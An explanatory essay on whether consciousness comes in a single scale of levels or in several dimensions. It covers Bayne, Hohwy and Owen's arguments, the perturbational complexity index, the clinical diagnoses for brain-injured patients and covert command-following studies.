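# Levels or dimensions of consciousness: the case against a single scale, and its use by CIFAR researchers

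## What a level of consciousness is supposed to measure

Doctors and neuroscientists often speak of a person's level of consciousness, meaning a position on a single scale with coma at or near the bottom and alert wakefulness at the top. In principle, every condition a person can be in has a place on this scale. If there is such a scale, a dreaming person must be more conscious than a mildly sedated one, less conscious, or equally conscious, but it is not obvious which. The dreamer may be having vivid experiences but is unaware of the room, while the sedated patient can still answer the nurse, slowly, but may be aware of little else.

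In 2016 the philosophers Tim Bayne and Jakob Hohwy and the neuroscientist Adrian Owen argued in "Are There Levels of Consciousness?" that conscious states differ in several respects and do not fall on a single scale. Hohwy puts it more simply in Monash University's *Changing our understanding of consciousness*, where he says that a person is either conscious or not, and that conscious states vary in how much the person is conscious of and what they do with it. A dreamer may rank above a sedated patient in one respect and below in another.

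### Experience, global states and contents

The word "conscious" has several uses, and the dispute concerns phenomenal consciousness. A creature is phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experience, so that there is something it is like to be that creature. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, distinguish this from access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's term for the functions that go with experience, such as verbal report, reasoning and the control of action. When someone drinks something bitter, the taste they experience is phenomenal, while their ability to remark on it is a matter of access. The two are hard to separate in practice because almost everything a doctor can check at the bedside is something the patient does.

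A creature's global state is its overall conscious condition at a time, such as alert wakefulness, dreaming or sedation. Unconscious conditions such as coma are usually included too. A content is a particular experience, such as seeing a face or feeling a pain. Two people who are both wide awake share a global state even if one is listening to a cello and the other has toothache. A scale of levels ranks global states, not contents. Cleeremans and colleagues mention disagreement over whether the two can be fully separated, and over whether there could be a global state with no content. They use "level" for the condition of the whole creature, but don't assume that levels are degrees. They write that this question is the subject of an "ongoing vibrant debate".

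### The clinical sequence

According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, the term "level of consciousness" was introduced to account for changes of global state in patients with disorders of consciousness, which can follow a severe brain injury. Research on these patients also cast doubt on the older assumption that a person is either conscious or not, because some patients seemed more conscious than others.

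The sequence begins with coma, in which patients keep their eyes closed and cannot be roused. Some patients who survive coma enter the vegetative state, in which they open their eyes and go through cycles of sleeping and waking but show only reflexes. Many clinicians now prefer the name unresponsive wakefulness syndrome, which describes the behaviour and leaves open what the patient experiences. In 2002 a working group led by the neuropsychologist Joseph Giacino published criteria for a further category, the minimally conscious state, for patients with limited or inconsistent but definite signs of awareness. Such a patient may follow a moving object with their eyes, or obey a simple instruction one day and not the next. Before 2002, a patient like this could easily receive the same diagnosis as someone who never responded. Patients emerge from the minimally conscious state when they can communicate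 reliably or use everyday objects properly.

Clinicians place patients in this sequence by their behaviour. The Glasgow Coma Scale, in use since 1974, adds scores for eye opening, speech and movement into a total. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* (Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues, 2020) describes the more detailed Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, which has 23 items in six groups covering hearing, vision, movement, use of the mouth, communication and arousal. Each group runs from reflexes to responses that require cognition. The researchers examined each patient five times over two or three days and kept the best result, which is sensible because these patients' responses come and go.

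In the resulting order, *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* says that patients in the minimally conscious state have a higher level of consciousness than vegetative patients, and that patients who have emerged from that state have a higher level still. This order is a good shorthand for recovery. A doctor who tells a family that the patient has moved up a level tells them something true and important. But the order is based on behaviour, and does not show that experience itself comes in larger and smaller amounts.

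### Wakefulness and awareness

In 2005 the neurologist Steven Laureys published a chart that has become the standard picture of levels of consciousness. Wakefulness is on the horizontal axis and awareness is on the vertical. Most ordinary conditions fall near the diagonal, which runs from coma and general anaesthesia at the bottom left, through deep sleep, light sleep and drowsiness, to full waking at the top right. Two conditions, the vegetative state and dreaming, lie well off the diagonal, because vegetative patients are awake but apparently unaware, and dreamers are asleep but aware.

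The chart does not rank the dreamer against the sedated patient, because the patient is more awake but perhaps less aware, and there is no rule for weighing wakefulness against awareness.

Laureys's labels also show how loosely the word "level" was already used. The chart labels the wakefulness axis "level of consciousness" and treats awareness as content. *Implicit–explicit gradient of nondual awareness or consciousness as such* calls this arrangement the most common map of consciousness, useful in neurology but rather incomplete. On the chart, a vegetative patient with open eyes has a fairly high level of consciousness, although the same patient has a very low one in the clinical sequence.

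### How the level became a number

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and colleagues have developed since the 1990s, made the amount of consciousness a theoretical quantity. Its proponents start from features that they say every experience must have, then work out what a physical system would need to have them. Most other theories start from the brain and try to explain what in it produces experience. Cleeremans and colleagues single out two of these features. Every experience is informative, because having it rules out a great many others, and integrated, because it comes as a single scene.

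The corresponding physical quantity is phi. Roughly, phi reflects how much of a system's cause-and-effect structure would be lost if the system were cut into parts at its weakest point. If the parts would carry on just as before, phi is zero. The theory equates phi with the amount of consciousness, and any physical system with the right properties has some. This claim is much stronger than the clinical one, because any two values of phi can be compared. If the theory is right, there is a fact about whether a dreamer is more conscious than a sedated patient, or a bat more conscious than a circuit board. Nobody can calculate phi for a brain, and Cleeremans and colleagues report the criticism that measuring it is difficult or infeasible for all but very simple systems.

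The perturbational complexity index (PCI) is a number that researchers can obtain from a living person. Casali and colleagues (2013), a group that included Tononi, introduced it in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* as an index of the level of consciousness. Researchers probe the brain directly because, as *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* explains, a severe injury can block both sensory input and movement, so a conscious patient may fail every test that requires a response. Measuring PCI takes four steps.

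1. The researchers hold a magnetic coil to the head and deliver a brief pulse, which sets off activity in the cortex underneath. Sixty electrodes on the scalp record the electrical response over the next 300 milliseconds. The researchers repeat this some 150 to 200 times and average the recordings, so that activity unrelated to the pulse mostly cancels out.
2. From the voltages on the scalp they estimate the currents at many points across the cortex, and a statistical test picks out the currents that the pulse really caused. This gives a grid with a row for each point and a column for each instant, holding a 1 wherever there was significant activity and a 0 everywhere else.
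3. They compress the grid with the Lempel-Ziv algorithm, which, as Scientific American's *A New Method to Measure Consciousness Discovered* points out, also compresses GIF images. The algorithm counts the distinct patterns it needs in order to reproduce the grid. A repetitive grid needs few.
4. A grid of almost nothing but zeros compresses well for a trivial reason, so they correct for the share of ones. If the grid has L entries, c distinct patterns and a share p of ones, then PCI = c × log₂L / (L × H), where H = −p log₂p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). A random grid scores close to 1 and a perfectly regular one close to 0.

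A score can be low for two reasons. The pulse may activate only a small patch of cortex, which means the areas of the brain are not interacting much. Or the response may spread widely but be the same everywhere, so that it compresses well despite its size. Casali and colleagues showed both in one sleeping volunteer. A pulse of ordinary strength produced a brief local response and a score of 0.21, while a stronger pulse produced a large slow wave across much of the cortex and a score of 0.23. The same person scored 0.51 when awake.

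Across all 52 people in the study, Casali and colleagues obtained these values:

| Condition | People | PCI |
|---|---|---|
| Awake, healthy | 32 | 0.44–0.67 |
| REM sleep, with a dream reported on waking | 1 | 0.46 |
| Falling asleep | 1 | 0.39 |
| Intermediate sedation with propofol | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Deep non-REM sleep | 6 | 0.18–0.28 |
| Deep sedation or general anaesthesia | 18 | 0.12–0.31 |
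| Locked-in syndrome (conscious but almost wholly paralysed) | 2 | 0.51–0.62 |
| Emerged from the minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 0.19–0.31 |

(The healthy volunteers appear in more than one row.)

PCI offers an answer to the opening question. The dreamer scored higher than any of the sedated volunteers, who at that dose responded only to a loud or repeated call of their name or to a mild shake. One dreamer is very little evidence, but if PCI measures the level of consciousness, the question is empirical and a larger sample would settle it. Casali and colleagues intended the index to work this way. They described a reliable scale for comparing different people in different conditions, and they took the intermediate scores under sedation as evidence that PCI follows graded changes.

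Later work has most firmly established a narrower claim, that PCI can distinguish conscious from unconscious states. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (2016) tested PCI on 150 people who could report whether they had been conscious, and produced the published cut-off of 0.31. As Sinitsyn and colleagues summarise it, the cut-off perfectly separated unconscious sleep and anaesthesia from wakefulness, and also from dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people have experiences but no contact with their surroundings. When applied to patients, using each patient's highest score from any stimulated site, it identified 94.7% of those in a minimally conscious state. Sinitsyn and colleagues then tested it on a new group in Moscow, where it identified 11 of 12 such patients.

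This is impressive, but a cut-off only sorts people into two groups. The volunteers' reports could confirm whether they had been conscious, but there was no similar check on whether someone who scores 0.60 is more conscious than someone who scores 0.45. The Moscow results give some reason to be cautious about reading the higher scores as a ranking. Minimally conscious patients with more complex behaviour, such as following commands, did not score significantly higher than the others, though with eight patients against four, only a large difference would have shown up.

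The success of PCI also does not show that integrated information theory is true. Cleeremans and colleagues insist that although the theory inspired the index, the index neither measures nor approximates phi, and that the results also fit rival theories. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* also denies that the success of complexity measures corroborates the theory, which claims much more than that conscious brains respond in complex ways.

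PCI tracks awareness rather than wakefulness, the axis that Laureys called level. Vegetative patients are awake but score as low as people under anaesthesia, while the dreamer was asleep and scored in the waking range. *Quantifying arousal and awareness in altered states of consciousness* supports this with a deep-learning method that scores arousal and awareness separately. The awareness score correlated closely with PCI, at 0.87 in sleep, 0.89 under anaesthesia and 0.77 in brain-injured patients. Researchers who try to measure a level of consciousness therefore mean an amount of awareness, and Bayne, Hohwy and Owen dispute that such an amount exists.

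### The authors and the CIFAR program

Two of the three have held senior positions at CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which runs long-term programs for researchers from many countries. Its program on brain, mind and consciousness grew out of an open competition. Western News reported that CIFAR had chosen four proposals from 260 letters of intent, one of them from Owen and the neuroscientist Melvyn Goodale, both of Western University in Ontario. They led the program from 2014. In March 2020 Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex and a fellow of the program since 2016, replaced Goodale, while Owen stayed on (Rutka 2020, *Anil Seth named co-director of Azrieli program in Brain, Mind & Consciousness*). In July 2026 the program's page, CIFAR's *Brain, Mind & Consciousness*, listed Bayne, the neuroscientist Liad Mudrik and Seth as co-directors and Owen as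 a fellow.

The link between the program and the 2016 paper is looser than this might suggest. The paper lists European, Australian and Canadian research grants, but none from CIFAR. Hohwy is not on the program's list of fellows. CIFAR's profile of Tim Bayne includes the paper among his relevant publications, as one would expect of a profile.

Other members have been comfortable describing consciousness in levels. Marcello Massimini, the corresponding author of the PCI paper, is a fellow of the program. Brain Canada's *Brain, Mind and Consciousness*, a summary from the years of Owen and Goodale, presents a finding by Seth and Massimini as evidence that the complexity of brain activity "correlates with level of consciousness". In 2025, Mudrik, Seth and a third member of the program wrote of a vibrant debate but did not take Bayne's side. CIFAR renewed the program in March 2026. The announcement,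 *CIFAR announces research program decisions for 2025-2026* (Do, 2026), describes the program's subject as consciousness in humans, nonhuman animals and "synthetic biological systems", and its aims include clinical and computational markers for detecting consciousness. It does not mention levels or dimensions. Some of the program's leading members hold the multidimensional view, but it is not a doctrine of the program.

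## The argument against ranking conscious states on one scale

The levels view holds that consciousness comes in degrees and that a person's global state depends only on how conscious they are. In *How to study consciousness as a natural phenomenon* (2019), an interview with Alessio Bucci and Matthieu Koroma, Bayne called this view "pretty obviously hopeless" because two people can be in different global states while being equally conscious. The critics have shown that the view is less obviously hopeless than he said.

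The 2016 paper makes two objections to levels of consciousness. If the first is correct, nobody is ever more conscious than anybody else. The second is more modest, claiming only that some pairs of global states can't be ranked against each other.

### Having a point of view

The first objection is short.

1. To be conscious is to have a subjective point of view.
2. A creature either has a subjective point of view or does not, and having one does not come in degrees.
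3. Therefore no conscious creature is more conscious than another.

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen compare consciousness with membership of the United Nations. China is far larger than Tuvalu and does far more at the UN, but it is not more of a member. Similarly, they argue, being conscious of more things does not make someone more conscious. A sighted person is conscious of colours that a blind person is not, but that is no reason to call the blind person less conscious. On this view, "How conscious is the patient?" is a bad question. Monash University suggests asking instead whether the patient is conscious of relatives' voices at the bedside or only of unintelligible noise.

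The philosopher Peter Carruthers takes the same position in *The Negative Semantic Argument* (The Brains Blog, 2020), though he accepts that many other things come in degrees. People can be half awake, or barely make out a shape in the mist. But he insists that it is "definitely, determinately, like something to be only partially awake", so only the wakefulness is partial.

Carruthers argues that because a mental state is either conscious or not, consciousness has no degrees. Andrew Lee, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks this doesn't follow. In *Degrees of Consciousness* (2023), Lee argues that the most prominent objections to degrees all fail. Lee's introductory essay, *The Light & the Room*, gives a counterexample: everything either has mass or does not, but a truck has more mass than a bicycle. So a property can come in degrees even if there is a sharp line between having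 it and lacking it.

UN membership is all-or-nothing in a stronger sense than mass, because one member can't have more of it than another. The comparison supports the argument only if consciousness is like membership rather than mass, which is what the two sides disagree about. Premise 2 claims both that a creature is either conscious or not and that one conscious creature can't be more conscious than another. The common intuition that the lights are either on or off supports only the first claim.

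Lee accepts part of the objection. One experience can be more vivid or complex than another without involving more consciousness, just as one tree can be taller or older than another without being more of a tree. But Lee distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". The first is whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, which Lee compares to the light in a room. The second is the particular way the creature feels, which is like the whole lit room. Two rooms with identical lights can have different furniture. It is hard to see what would make one way of feeling greater than another, but it makes sense to ask whether the light is brighter in one creature than in another. Lee thinks nobody can answer that yet, because nobody knows what makes a creature feel some way at all.

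Some philosophers hold that "conscious", in the sense of having experience, is never a gradable adjective, meaning one that goes with "more" or "slightly", so even asking whether one person is more conscious than another is a mistake about language. Lee and Mankowitz (2026), in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, reply that it is sometimes gradable, and that it then belongs with the minimal-standard adjectives, such as "bent". A rod with even a slight bend is bent, though another rod can be more bent, whereas a person needs more than some height to be tall. If "conscious" works like "bent", Hohwy can be right that a person is always either conscious or not, and a neurologist can also be right to call one patient more conscious than another.

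Many sentences about degrees of "what it's like" sound wrong. Few people would say that there is slightly something it is like to be a bee. Lee and Mankowitz respond to this objection, and point out that each camp has to explain why competent speakers on the other side are confused about an ordinary word. Their argument makes it difficult to dismiss talk of degrees as nonsense, but grammar alone cannot show that anyone is actually more conscious than anyone else.

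### Degrees and borderline cases

Lee treats whether consciousness comes in degrees and whether it has borderline cases as independent questions. In a borderline case, there is no fact about whether a creature is conscious at all. A creature with only a sliver of feeling is still definitely conscious, just as a very dim light is definitely on. Mass has degrees but no borderline cases. Life seems to be the reverse, because a virus is a borderline case of a living thing but a dog is not more alive than a fern. Doctors may be unable to tell whether a coma patient is conscious, but that does not make the patient a borderline case, because there may be a fact that the doctors have no way of finding out.

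Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, defends the existence of borderline cases by arguing against three alternatives: that nothing is conscious, that everything is, or that there is a sharp line between conscious and nonconscious systems. Schwitzgebel finds the first two highly counterintuitive. Against a sharp line, Schwitzgebel argues that nearly every scientific theory explains consciousness by something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information spreads through the brain, and gives no reason to draw the line in one place rather than slightly to either side. The usual reply is that nobody can conceive of a borderline case. Schwitzgebel agrees that in a sense nobody can imagine or remember one, but thinks that being able to do so is the wrong standard.

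Schwitzgebel counts Bayne, Hohwy and Owen among those who deny that consciousness has borderline cases. If Schwitzgebel is right that it does, premise 2 is false as stated, because some creatures neither clearly have a point of view nor clearly lack one. But this would not show that conscious states can be ranked by level. The dreamer and the sedated patient are both definitely conscious, so borderline cases at the bottom of the scale don't help to rank them.

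### Dreaming, sedation and psychedelics

The second objection does not depend on the first.

1. If global states are levels of consciousness, then of any two global states, either one is higher or they are equal.
2. Some pairs of global states, such as REM dreaming and light sedation, have no such order.
3. Therefore global states are not levels of consciousness.

Premise 1 describes what mathematicians call a total order, which ranks every pair of items. Ranking people by height gives a total order. A partial order may leave some pairs unranked.

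Premise 2 rests on the possibility that the dreamer has richer experience while the sedated patient has more contact with the room. A defender of levels could answer that the perturbational complexity index does rank them, but any single number produces a ranking. Body mass index, for example, ranks people, but not by health. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* suggests that complexity measures may collapse several dimensions into one variable. If so, the ranking would partly reflect how the index combines them.

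Bayne and Carter (2018), in *Dimensions of consciousness and the psychedelic state*, reject some researchers' description of the psychedelic state as a higher state of consciousness, because psychedelic drugs affect different aspects of consciousness in fundamentally different ways. Compared with ordinary waking, perception and imagination seem to become richer and more vivid, while attention, decision-making and control of the will tend to get worse.

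In the 2019 interview, Bayne explains that the target was the claim that the psychedelic state is higher in the same sense in which the vegetative state is lower. If it were, people on psychedelics should show general improvements in cognitive function, and they do not. Bayne allows that the state may be higher in some other sense. This concession is sensible, but it means that the psychedelic evidence counts against only one scale, the clinical one extended upwards. A theorist who equates the level of consciousness with the richness of experience could accept all of the evidence and still call the state higher.

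The more general reply to the second objection is that a property can come in degrees even if not every pair of cases can be ranked. Lee points out that size, health and athleticism each have several dimensions and still come in degrees. One patient may have worse cholesterol than another but better blood pressure, and there may be no fact about which is healthier. Both are still healthier than a third who is worse on every measure. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* attributes the same point to the philosophers Martin Fortier-Davy and Raphaël Millière, in their commentary on Bayne and Carter, *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*. Even if some pairs of conscious states cannot be ranked, "more conscious than" can still be meaningful for the rest.

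Suppose researchers could score global states from 0 to 10 on three dimensions: the range of contents a person can experience, the ability to report them, and control of attention. The scores and weights below are made up. The last two columns give weighted averages, first with equal weights and then with 0.7 for content range and 0.15 for each of the others.

| State | Content range | Report | Attentional control | Equal weights | Content-heavy weights |
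|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Dreaming | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.65 |
| Sedation | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3.45 |

Waking scores higher than dreaming and sedation on every dimension, so it ranks first whatever the weights are. The order of the other two depends on the weights. Sedation ranks higher with equal weights, but dreaming ranks higher with the content-heavy weights. They tie when content range has a weight of one half and report and attention have a quarter each.

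So conscious states have a total order only if something determines the weights. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* describes a framework by the philosophers Justin D'Ambrosio and Brian Hedden. They call a rule for combining dimensions an aggregation function, and a rule is admissible if it is consistent with the meaning of a word such as "healthy" or "conscious". If only one rule is admissible, every pair of states has a definite order. If several are, only the pairs on which they all agree have a definite order. If none is, the dimensions do not combine into an overall ranking. Most people would reject a rule that ranked health by eyesight alone, but nobody has a good argument for rejecting either set of weights for consciousness in the table.

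The second objection therefore succeeds against a single scale for all global states, unless someone can produce the right rule. It does not show that all rankings are mistaken. Waking still ranks above light sedation in the example, and the clinical sequence from the vegetative state through the minimally conscious state to recovery could hold for the same reason, if patients who move along it improve without getting worse in any respect.

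The more dimensions consciousness has, the fewer pairs of states are likely to be comparable. Lee considers the possibility that consciousness varies along a very large number of dimensions, in which case almost no two states would be comparable. If the dimensions are independent and each is equally likely to favour either of two states, the chance that one state ranks higher on all n dimensions is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. That is one in four with three dimensions, and one in 512 with ten. Real dimensions are probably correlated, since a brain injury that damages attention often damages memory and speech as well, so the true chance would be higher.

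Bayne also moves too quickly in saying, in the interview, that rejecting the levels account requires a multidimensional one. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* mentions another possibility, that waking and dreaming consciousness differ in kind and do not fall on any continuous scale. The second objection is compatible with that, so the case for dimensions has to come from how well they describe the states.

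### Whether a single experience can be more or less conscious

The philosopher Peter Fazekas and the neuroscientist Morten Overgaard replied to the paper in 2016. They accepted that global states have several dimensions, but thought that Bayne, Hohwy and Owen had missed degrees of another sort, in how conscious a person is of one particular content. Someone may see a face clearly, or may see it only dimly for an instant. According to *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?*, Fazekas and Overgaard hold that awareness of the face varies with how degraded it is compared with normal, clear perception. They later proposed three ways in which it can vary, each with a counterpart in the brain:

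- intensity, which goes with the strength of the neural response;
- specificity, which goes with its precision;
- stability over time, which goes with its duration.

In experiments, people who see a shape flash on a screen often say that their experience of it was vague. The original paper, by Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, suggests that these people may be uncertain about what they experienced, or may have experienced only coarse information, such as that something round was there. Neither possibility implies that they were only partly conscious of the shape. Schwitzgebel believes in borderline consciousness, but he agrees about cases like this. He holds that someone who imagines a speckled hen without imagining a definite number of speckles is still definitely having an experience. Lee compares such experiences to an impressionist painting, which represents a scene imprecisely although there is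 nothing imprecise about the brushstrokes themselves.

In *Response to Fazekas and Overgaard*, Bayne, Hohwy and Owen (2016) fell back on their first objection. They argued that experiences differ in the quality of their content, but that a person with a clear experience does not have more of a subjective point of view than a person with a degraded one. This reply is consistent, but it has the weakness that Lee found in the first objection, and it makes the dispute partly verbal. Both sides agree that seeing a face dimly differs from seeing it clearly, and that the difference comes in degrees. They disagree about whether to describe it as a difference in the content or in the awareness of that content, and a participant's report that the face looked vague fits either description. Intensity is perhaps the best case for Fazekas and Overgaard, because a faint experience can be full of detail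 and the person can be quite certain about it. But the faintness may just be part of the content.

### What would count as a degree of consciousness

If the first objection does not rule out degrees of consciousness, we still need to know what a degree of consciousness would be. For Lee, one creature is more conscious than another if it has more of whatever consciousness is. Most quantities that vary among conscious creatures do not qualify. A degree of consciousness has to meet a threshold condition, which is that a creature has more than zero of it exactly when the creature is conscious. Brain weight fails this condition because it stays the same when a person loses consciousness under a general anaesthetic. A degree of consciousness also has to be an amount of consciousness itself, rather than of some feature that conscious creatures have, as trees have height.

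The quantity that meets these conditions varies by theory. Lee concludes that whether consciousness comes in degrees depends on which theory of consciousness is correct, but that most current theories imply that it does.

Integrated information theory is the clearest case of a single scale, because it equates consciousness with a quantity, phi. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* explains that, under the theory, a system is conscious only if its phi is higher than that of the smaller systems inside it and the larger systems it belongs to. A cluster of neurons in a conscious brain could therefore have some phi without being conscious. Phi measures degree of consciousness only for systems that meet this condition, and it gives a total order of those systems.

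Bayne responds in the interview that proponents of integrated information theory may use "level" for phi if they like, but that only people who already accept the theory have a reason to follow them. Bayne thinks phi is clearly not what researchers have meant by "level", because they expect a rise in level to bring better cognition and behaviour. Phi can indeed rise without either improving, since Tononi accepts that a simple grid of logic gates could have an arbitrarily large phi while processing nothing. But if the theory were true, phi would be the amount of consciousness regardless of what doctors had meant by "level". Bayne therefore needs to show that the theory is false to resist the scale, and the point about usage does not show this.

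Global workspace theory is harder to assess. According to this theory, a content becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many systems at once, such as memory, reasoning and speech. Lee classes it with theories that treat consciousness as a container. A creature is conscious because it has the workspace, and what its experience is like depends on the workspace's contents. Putting more into the workspace would then make the creature conscious of more without making it more conscious, as Bayne, Hohwy and Owen say. Consciousness could come in degrees only if creatures can have more or less of a workspace.

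Schwitzgebel thinks consciousness can come in degrees, since nervous systems can share information to a greater or lesser degree. Even snails and jellyfish use neural signals to coordinate whole-body movements. If any sharing at all is enough for consciousness, then the amount of sharing meets the threshold condition, and a jellyfish is slightly conscious. If consciousness requires a good deal of sharing, the amount fails the condition, because a creature can have some of it without being conscious. The amount of sharing would then be like age, which determines whether someone is legally an adult but doesn't make a sixty-year-old more of an adult than a thirty-year-old.

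Sharing information doesn't obviously give a single scale either. *What does it mean for consciousness to be multidimensional?* reports that Bayne and Carter take the workspace theory to be unidimensional. But Schwitzgebel discusses a closely related theory, on which conscious states are those with "fame in the brain", and asks how much fame a state needs, with which systems, and for how long. One creature might share information briefly among many systems, and another might share it for longer among a few. The workspace theory would need a further rule to determine which is more conscious.

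## Dimensions in place of levels, and their use with brain-injured patients

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen propose replacing the scale with a space that has several dimensions. Each dimension is one respect in which global states can differ in degree. A person's condition at a given moment is a point in the space. A global state such as light sedation is a region, because two lightly sedated people need not be in exactly the same condition. Nobody knows how many dimensions there are or what most of them are, and the 2016 paper only sketches two families of dimensions.

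### Gating and functional dimensions

Gating restricts which contents can enter consciousness in a given global state. An alert person recognizes a friend's face and hears speech as meaningful, while a sedated or brain-injured person may see only shapes and hear only sounds.

The evidence for gating comes largely from experiments on hearing. Researchers play noise, ordinary speech and sentences with ambiguous words, such as "there were dates and pears in the fruit bowl". An ambiguous sentence takes extra work to understand, so extra brain activity suggests the listener is following the meaning. Some brain-injured patients respond only to sound, some also distinguish speech from noise, and a few respond to meaning. In 2007 Matthew Davis and colleagues found a similar gradation in healthy volunteers sedated with propofol. The temporal lobes kept responding to speech at every dose, but the extra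 response to ambiguous sentences disappeared even under light sedation.

The experiments show that speech processing comes in grades. Brains process a good deal of speech unconsciously, so a response to speech does not prove that the person consciously hears it. The conclusion that sedation gates experience, removing the experience of meaning before the experience of sound, is natural but requires a further inference.

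Functional dimensions concern what a person can do with the contents of consciousness, such as reporting them, reasoning about them, remembering them or acting on them. For example, a dreamer terrified of a burglar has a vivid experience but cannot act on it by getting up and locking the door.

The dimensions may constrain one another. Reasoning about something requires keeping it in mind for a moment, so a state with good reasoning and no short-term memory probably never occurs. With enough constraints like this, most combinations of values would be ruled out. In the extreme case, every state that occurs would lie along a single curve, and a doctor who knew a patient's position on it would know the patient's whole global state. A single scale would then work well even though consciousness had several dimensions, just as a single size number works for most children's clothes even though height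 and weight are different things. The clinical sequence may be so useful because severe injuries tend to damage many capacities together. Dreaming and the psychedelic state are harder to place on a single scale, so whether one scale is good enough depends on which states one wants to compare.

The 2016 paper illustrates the proposal with radar charts, in which each spoke is a dimension and each global state makes a different shape. The charts do not plot data. *Reforming the Taxonomy in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bayne, Hohwy and Owen, 2017) includes a similar illustration with eight dimensions, which were "chosen here for illustrative purposes only", according to its caption.

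### Current experiences and capacities

Dreaming and the minimally conscious state do not fit easily into the same space, because placing them together compares what one person is experiencing with what another could experience. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen call dreaming an occurrent state, defined by the experiences a person is having at the time. The minimally conscious state is dispositional. It is defined by what a patient is able to experience and do, so doctors do not withdraw the diagnosis whenever the patient falls into dreamless sleep.

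McKilliam (2020), in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, solves this by treating every global state as a matter of capacities. Someone who knows how to bake cookies can't do so while asleep, because sleep takes that capacity offline. In the same way, a global state determines which of a creature's consciousness-related capacities are online, including the range and quality of contents it can experience, its control over attention, and the cognitive systems that can use those contents. In alert wakefulness, all of a creature's consciousness-related capacities are online, so a baby can be as fully awake as an adult despite having fewer of them.

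McKilliam argues that current experience cannot define a global state, because very different experiences can occur in the same state and the same experience can occur in different states. For example, people sometimes dream that they have woken up, and the dream can be indistinguishable from waking.

McKilliam allows that a creature with more capacities online is, in a sense, more conscious. But two states may have the same number of capacities online, and then neither is necessarily higher. Counting capacities is also not straightforward, because the total depends on whether seeing colour and seeing shape are one capacity or two.

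The account works well for dreaming, but a diagnosis must describe the best state the patient can reach, because in dreamless sleep a minimally conscious patient can use few capacities, much like anyone else. This fits the clinical practice of examining a patient several times and keeping the best result.

### Tennis and the rooms of a house

In 2006 Owen and colleagues reported a way to detect consciousness in patients who cannot respond. Researchers ask the patient to imagine either playing tennis or walking around the rooms of their home, for 30 seconds at a time, while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records their brain activity. In healthy people, imagining tennis activates the supplementary motor area, which helps plan movements. Imagining the house activates the parahippocampal gyrus, which responds to places, along with parts of the parietal and premotor cortex. Bayne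 and colleagues report that a significant minority of unresponsive patients show the same activity as healthy volunteers, in time with the instructions.

Covert command-following means obeying an instruction in a way visible only in brain activity. Bayne and colleagues argue that it is as good a sign of consciousness as squeezing a hand on request, because a squeeze does not count as evidence merely by being visible. Their argument is convincing, since a patient who keeps up a mental task for half a minute and stops on cue is doing much more than reacting to a word.

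Some patients can do more. One patient diagnosed as vegetative used the two kinds of imagery to answer yes or no to six questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. He got five right, and the sixth produced no clear activity. Another patient, whom doctors had repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 16 years, watched an eight-minute Alfred Hitchcock film about a small boy playing with a loaded revolver he thinks is a toy. In regions involved in following the plot, his brain activity rose and fell with that of healthy viewers. Laforge, Gonzalez-Lara and colleagues (2020), in *Individualized assessment of residual cognition in patients with disorders of consciousness*, ran a similar test at the bedside with electroencephalography (EEG), which needs only electrodes on the scalp. In 38% of non-responsive patients, brain activity during a film correlated with that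 of healthy viewers.

In a meta-analysis that Bayne and colleagues cite, about 15% of patients with a behavioural diagnosis of vegetative state could follow commands covertly. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues published a study of 353 patients at six centres in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Of the 241 who did not respond to instructions at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed them covertly on fMRI, EEG or both. Of the 112 who did respond at the bedside, only 43 (38%) passed the covert test. Because most patients who could visibly follow instructions failed the covert test, failing it is poor evidence that a patient is unconscious.

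These tasks also produce cases that are hard to rank, though the differences may not be in consciousness. Suppose one patient can imagine tennis but not the house, and another the house but not tennis. Some healthy people are poor at picturing places, and nobody thinks this puts them in a different global state. Both patients understood an instruction and kept following it, which is most of what the tasks reveal about consciousness. The important comparison is between a patient with rich experience but little control over it and one with limited experience but good control. Imagery tasks are badly suited to finding the first kind of patient, because anyone who passes must have a fair amount of control.

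### Reforming the diagnoses

The 2017 paper starts from a puzzle about the clinical categories, which are supposed to distinguish patients by their capacity for consciousness but rely on purely behavioural criteria. A patient who answers questions in a scanner but never moves is correctly diagnosed as vegetative under the official criteria.

Bayne and colleagues consider a modest reform that would keep the existing categories but allow brain-based tests to count towards them. A patient who imagined tennis on request could then be diagnosed as minimally conscious. They respond to the objection that these tests lack validation by arguing that some behavioural tests lack it too. For example, the standard examination treats following an object with the eyes as a sign of consciousness, although people make many eye movements unconsciously.

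They also describe three more radical reforms:

- Divide the existing categories further. Patients who have emerged from the minimally conscious state could be split according to whether they can communicate, with those who show only high-level thought in a lower subcategory. This would keep the ranking and make it finer.
- Replace the categories with groups that have no fixed order. One group might have varied sensations and emotions but poor control of thought and action, and another the opposite.
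- Treat the groups as regions in a multidimensional space. Doctors could then record that a patient is near the edge of a group, or is ahead of another patient in one respect and behind in another.

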